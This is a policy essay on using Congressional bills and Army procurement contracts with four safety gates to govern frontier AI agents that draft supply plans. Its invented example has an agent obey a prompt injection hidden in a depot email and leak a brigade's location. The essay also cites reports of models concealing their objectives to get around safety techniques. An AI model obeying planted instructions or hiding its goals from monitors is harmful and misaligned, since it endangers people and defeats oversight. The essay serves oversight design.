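| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, government evaluators inside companies, civil penalties and an emergency power | Discussion draft |
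| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised text released in November |

MONITOR comes closest to a milestone review. If the regulator refused approval, the developer couldn't release the model to anyone, which would harm the developer far more than losing one customer. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, even though the June executive order describes its testing as voluntary.

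The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an Army supplier's AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have a claim against the developer, whereas an Army contract would normally protect only the Army. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which no purchasing office could do.

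FRONTIER has changed the most. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* traces it to a draft of nearly 300 pages by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Critics attacked that draft for overriding state laws. The July version still overrode state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. It also set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work in an emergency. *Congress moves at tech pace* called it a visibility bill with "a big stick attached". Trahan's November revision made federal law a minimum that states can exceed.

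### The case for regulation, and its limits

In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself, and Maloy says that developers should show "they've done their homework" before wide use. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compares AI with social media, which Congress left largely to regulate itself. He wants independent monitors inside AI companies and says only legislation can require them everywhere. A developer that dislikes a contract's terms can refuse to sell to the government and release its model anyway, so contracts can't impose monitors on every company.

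The main argument against requiring approval before release is that it would cause delay, an objection technology leaders raised to the draft of the June order. A slow regulator could hold back a model that finds security flaws or fixes an older model's faults. Large developers could also meet licensing requirements more easily than a new competitor could.

How well such reviews work depends heavily on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about an OpenAI proposal that would require CAISI to test models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the tests ran late, so the review would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. MONITOR would avoid that loophole if developers had to wait for approval, but an understaffed regulator would then face heavy pressure to approve models it hadn't properly examined.

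Even a strong regulator would miss things that matter to a military buyer. It could check whether a model helps people make pathogens, but it would have no reason to check how often the model leaves blood out of an Army supply plan. The Army can use a contract to limit how often that happens, require tests with its software, control updates and withhold payment. The contract can also cover a version built only for classified networks, which a law about public release might not apply to.

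A contract can also take effect sooner than the SAFE AI draft. Most of the draft's measures would begin 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, about six months after the Pentagon is due to finish assessing the systems it already uses.

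## A worked example: a frontier AI contract with four safety gates

An agency can put safety gates into its own contracts without waiting for Congress. The contract in this example is invented, including its numbers and events. The US Army wants an AI agent that drafts supply plans for its brigades, and it will pay a frontier developer up to $200 million over three years. The Army worries most that the agent will leave something critical, such as fuel or blood, out of a plan and that nobody will notice.

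One named official makes and signs a written decision at every gate. That person does not work for the logistics staff who want the agent.

| | Gate 1: before award | Gate 2: before a limited trial | Gate 3: before operational use | Gate 4: before any new version or wider permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry criteria | The developer names the exact version, shares its test results and agrees to admit the Army's testers | The agent stays within its permissions in 300 simulated tasks, and staff can cut it off within five minutes | The agent makes no critical omission in 600 past plans, and planners catch nine in ten planted errors | The Gate 3 limits still hold, with more testing for larger changes |
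| Evidence | The developer's safety assessment, any CAISI findings and an outline safety case | Logs from a copy of the Army's systems, including attacks hidden in documents | Test results, every incident from the trial and a full safety case | Repeat tests, a comparison with the old version and logs from daily use |
| Tester | Government specialists, who rerun a sample of the developer's tests | A federally funded research centre | The Army's operational testers, with working planners | The research centre for versions, operational testers for permissions |
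| Decider | The named official | The named official | The named official | The named official, or a deputy for minor updates |
| Money released | $10 million | $30 million | $60 million | $100 million, in instalments |
| After a failure | No award, and the Army turns to the next bidder | One retest within 60 days, then the contract ends | The trial continues at its present size for up to 90 days while the parties fix the fault | The Army keeps the last approved version and the existing permissions |

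The first $10 million pays for installing the model on an Army network and building the copy of the Army's systems. The $30 million covers six months in which 200 planners use the agent and check every plan it writes. After Gate 3, $60 million extends the agent to 5,000 planners for a year. The last $100 million covers the remaining 15 months. Of that, $60 million pays for keeping an approved version running, in five quarterly payments. The Army pays the other $40 million in two equal parts, the first only if it lets the agent send orders to depots and the second only if it then lets the agent redirect convoys. New versions must pass Gate 4 from the start of the trial, long before the money tied to that gate becomes available.

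When the official decides on operational use, the Army has paid a fifth of the price. Britain, by contrast, had paid more than half the price of Ajax by the end of 2021.

The quarterly payments continue if a new version fails, provided the developer keeps the old one running. If a refusal stopped the payments, the developer would have a reason not to offer improved versions, and the official would face a dispute over $12 million after every refusal.

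Suppose the developer passes Gate 1. At Gate 2, testers hide an instruction in a depot's email telling the agent to send a brigade's location to an outside address, and the agent obeys in four of the 300 tasks. The developer fixes this and passes the retest. At Gate 3, the agent gets through all 600 past plans without a critical omission, but the planners catch only 210 of 300 planted errors, because many of them stopped reading the annexes in the third month. The official therefore refuses approval. The Army changes the screen so that planners must confirm fuel, ammunition and blood separately. In a second test they catch 282, and the official approves operational use. The model was the same in both tests, so a review of the model alone would have missed the problem.

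### The contract tools

The Army could set up this arrangement with existing contract tools. An option gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy more at an agreed price before a set date. The trial, the year of operational use and each wider permission would be options, so an official could refuse approval without breaking the contract. But if the tests run past that date, the Army must either buy without the results or lose the agreed price, so the contract should extend the date whenever the developer delays a test.

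With performance-based payments, the government pays when the supplier reaches an event that both sides can check. The event should be a result, such as the system completing 300 tasks within its permissions, because a supplier could "support testing" for months without passing a test. These payments are a form of financing, and the government can normally recover them if the supplier defaults.

Acceptance is the buyer's formal agreement that a delivery meets the contract, and afterwards the buyer has fewer grounds to reject the delivery. The Army should accept a numbered version of the model rather than "the service", because otherwise the developer could replace the model after acceptance.

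The government can terminate a contract for default when a supplier breaks the terms, or for convenience when it no longer wants the product. If it terminates for convenience, it usually pays for work already done. The White House named both forms in NSPM-11. The Army would rarely need either after a failed gate, since it can decline the next option. It would use termination if the developer secretly changed the model or hid an incident.

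Compensation after an accident is a poor substitute for any of these tools. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The Army could also use an other transaction agreement for the first two gates and treat the agreement's success test as the third, provided the agreement made meeting the safety limits a condition of success.

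### Developers' own thresholds

At Gate 1, the Army could use the thresholds developers already have for deciding when their models are dangerous. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends which safeguards are enough.

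Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns models that could automate research, including AI research. The fourth matters most to an Army buyer. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that have enough independence and capacity for deception to make serious sabotage plausible. Anthropic expects that this threshold could eventually apply to systems inside governments. The buyer has some control over whether its system meets the threshold, because it decides what the agent can access.

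At Gate 1, the developer would state which of its thresholds the model has reached and which safeguards apply to the Army's version. But the developer can change its thresholds. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Customers don't vote on changes to the policy, which the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose and the board approves after consulting a trust that helps govern the company.

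The contract should therefore cite a dated version and require the developer to tell the Army about any later change. The thresholds also concern catastrophes, so an agent could be far below all of them and still leave blood out of one plan in 20.

### Safety cases and defence-grade standards

A safety case could cover the everyday failures. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a traditional safety case as an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A claim in the Army's safety case might be that a specific version of the agent, used by trained planners who check its work, omits something critical from no more than one plan in 200. Separate arguments would show that the agent can't send orders, that planners catch most errors and that staff can restore the old version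 within an hour.

The case should also list "defeaters", which are reasons the claim might be false. If all 600 test plans came from peacetime exercises, for example, they may be a poor guide to plans written while an enemy is attacking the depots.

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI developers use the terms of safety engineering without their original meaning. They criticise Google DeepMind's framework for using a safety case to set a target, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target already derived from an analysis of acceptable risk. They also think that a promise not to cause "large-scale catastrophe" is too vague to verify, and that general benchmarks and red-teaming can't show that a model is fit for a specific military task.

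They want AI to meet the kind of numerical standard that engineers use for other dangerous systems. One such scale, the Safety Integrity Level, has four bands based on how often a system fails when someone needs it:

| Level | Failures per use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The Army's limit of one omission in 200 plans is 0.5%, which would fall in the second-lowest band. The comparison is rough, because engineers designed the scale for safety equipment. Reaching the top band through tests of the model alone would take at least 30,000 plans without an omission. Checking them at half an hour each would take 15,000 hours, compared with 300 hours for the 600 plans in Gate 3.

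Several layers of protection make a stricter standard more realistic. If the agent omits something critical in one plan in 200 and planners catch nine in ten of those omissions, one plan in 2,000 still has a critical omission after review, which is in the third band. This estimate holds only if planners are as good at catching the agent's real errors as the planted ones, and they may not be if the real ones look more plausible.

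Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that experts in a democracy should measure risk and leave others to decide how much is acceptable. They want legislatures and the public involved in that decision. The Army contract follows part of this advice, since the developer supplies evidence about a limit it did not set. But an Army official sets that limit, which is a weak substitute for public debate. The Army could at least send its limits to the defence committees before asking for bids.

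They also reject average human performance as a safety standard, partly because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to treat "better than a human" as a pass. Still, the Army should measure how often its planners omit something critical when they work without the agent. If they do so in one plan in 50, rejecting an agent that does so in one in 150 could leave soldiers worse off.

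The official should fix every limit before testing starts. Testers can propose changes, but neither the developer nor the logistics staff can change a limit. Loosening a limit should require written reasons and the agreement of the official's superior. Nobody should be able to change a limit for a version after seeing that version's test results.

### A new version every 60 days

Suppose the developer releases a new version every 60 days and each review takes 45 days. Planners get a version on day 45, and its successor comes out on day 60, so they have the newest version for 15 days in every 60. A 30-day review would give them 30 days. If releases are T days apart and a review takes R days, planners have the newest version for (T − R)/T of the time, which falls to zero when R is as long as T.

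The delay is less serious than that share makes it sound. With a 45-day review, the version in use is between 45 and 105 days old, so planners are never more than one release behind. But the review would still miss the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. A 30-day review would meet it only if connecting the model to Army systems took no extra time.

The Army could save time by testing less when less has changed, or by starting before the public release.

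| Review rule, with six releases in 360 days | Days on the newest version |
|---|---|
| 45 days for every version | 90 |
| 30 days for every version | 180 |
| 15 days for five updates and 45 for one new model | 240 |
| 45 days for every version, starting 30 days before release | 270 |

Early access gives the best result without shortening a test, so the Army should ask for it in the contract. The developer may refuse, or may change the model during those 30 days, in which case the testers would have to repeat some of their work.

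A shorter test for minor updates is risky because retraining a model can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. The F-35's testers similarly found faults in functions that had worked in earlier software. Testers should therefore examine the part that changed and also a small random sample from the whole job. But 200 plans without an error would not by themselves support a limit below 1.5%. To approve the update at 0.5%, the official has to assume that it mostly behaves like its predecessor, and should ask planners to check its plans more closely for the first few weeks.

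Anthropic uses a similar shortcut. It publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each model, and usually analyses similar models together. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable. In the Army contract, the testers should make that judgement, because the developer would benefit from calling every change minor.

### A gate on buying, not on building

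The comparison with weapons fails most clearly on whether a refusal stops development. Refusing Milestone B would have stopped work on the hypothetical radar, but a model that the Army refuses at Gate 1 already exists, and everyone else can still buy it.

Developers themselves control the gates on development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical threshold. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described its response to this and to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It had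 also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

This looks like a serious gate that placed a real burden on the developer. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the evaluations and decided when to resume, and no customer appears to have had a formal say. A purchase contract could require the developer to tell the Army about such a finding, but it could not realistically control when OpenAI trains its next model.

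If a model can help someone make a pathogen, keeping it from Army planners does little to reduce that danger while the public can still buy it. Central testers are better placed to look for such capabilities. The Army's own testers should concentrate on what the Army controls: the task, the permissions, the data and the people who check the work.

Permissions deserve special attention because developers' evidence may become less reliable. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Withholding an agent's means of sending orders prevents it from sending a bad one, whatever its objectives are.

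The milestone model applies better to anything the developer builds specially for the Army, such as a version for classified networks or software that connects the agent to depots, because the Army pays for that work and can stop it.

### Less than a day's revenue

The contract gives the Army little financial leverage. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion. At that pace, the company takes in $200 million in about 22 hours. OpenAI would need about a day and a half, based on the $50 billion annual rate in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

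Spread evenly over three years, the contract is worth about $17 million a quarter. That is 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and less than 0.2% of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue as reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Agencies would need about 37 such contracts running at once, all with the same conditions, to account for 5% of OpenAI's sales.

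The government has other leverage, as Anthropic's experience shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that the company believes the Pentagon's supply-chain designation could put billions of dollars in revenue at risk. Fortune (2026) counts the government's June restrictions on Anthropic's two newest models as a second blacklisting. Both actions hurt the company far more than losing a $200 million contract would.

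But neither is a suitable penalty for failing a gate, because either would discourage developers from sharing bad news. A developer that fails a gate should lose only the next payment.

### Whether suppliers would refuse

With so little money at stake, a developer might reject the terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this can happen, though that dispute was about uses of the model rather than tests. OpenAI and Anthropic already give CAISI access to their models, and Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment, so much of the evidence for Gate 1 should exist already.

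Developers would probably object more to the other terms. Keeping an old version running takes chips that could serve other customers, and the quarterly payments partly compensate for this. A developer may also be unwilling to give testers a model with its safeguards removed. The Army doesn't need such a model for supply planning and shouldn't ask for it.

The Army should invite at least two developers to Gate 1. If all of them refuse, it should find out which term they object to before dropping any. If it is the limit on omissions itself, their objection is useful evidence about the agent.

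### Whether waivers would hollow out the gates

The contract should allow waivers, because a brigade under attack may need the agent before the tests are finished. These waivers need limits, unlike the open-ended ones in the directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board probably couldn't rewrite a signed contract, but it could remove a Pentagon rule requiring gates in future contracts.

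NSPM-11 is a better template, because its exceptions for suppliers expire within a year and agency heads must report them. But a year is far too long for a model that changes every 60 days. The Army's waivers should expire after 60 days, when planners would go back to the last approved version. The official's superior should sign each waiver and send it to the defence committees with the testers' full report.

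A waiver should also not release the payment tied to the gate. The Army would pay for the emergency use by the day, and the developer would still have to pass the test to receive the $60 million. Leaders determined to skip the tests could still do so, because the Army can always choose not to enforce its own conditions, but there would at least be a record of who made that decision.

### Whether rivals would move faster

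The Department of War's January strategy argues for putting speed first. It calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which troops use AI, give feedback within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. It also calls for officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. This makes a lot of sense, and Gate 2 is meant to allow such experimentation while people check every plan.

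Anthropic makes a related argument about development, warning in its policy that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a weaker objection to purchase gates, because the Army's review delays only the Army's use of the developer's next model, not the model's development.

That delay can still do harm. Suppose planners produce 1,000 plans a day, and the current version omits something critical from four of them. A new version would cut that to two, so a 45-day review leads to 90 extra omissions. But some new versions are worse. If a bad one makes 20 omissions a day and the Army takes 20 days to notice, skipping the review results in 320 extra omissions. On these numbers, a review that catches every bad version is worth the delay only if more than about one version in five is bad. With a 15-day review, that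 threshold falls to about one in 12.

Supporters of speed therefore have a good case against long reviews of routine updates to a drafting tool. Their case is weaker once the agent sends orders itself, because planners no longer see its mistakes before the depots act on them. A bad version could then do much more damage in 20 days, so the full 45-day review would be easier to justify.
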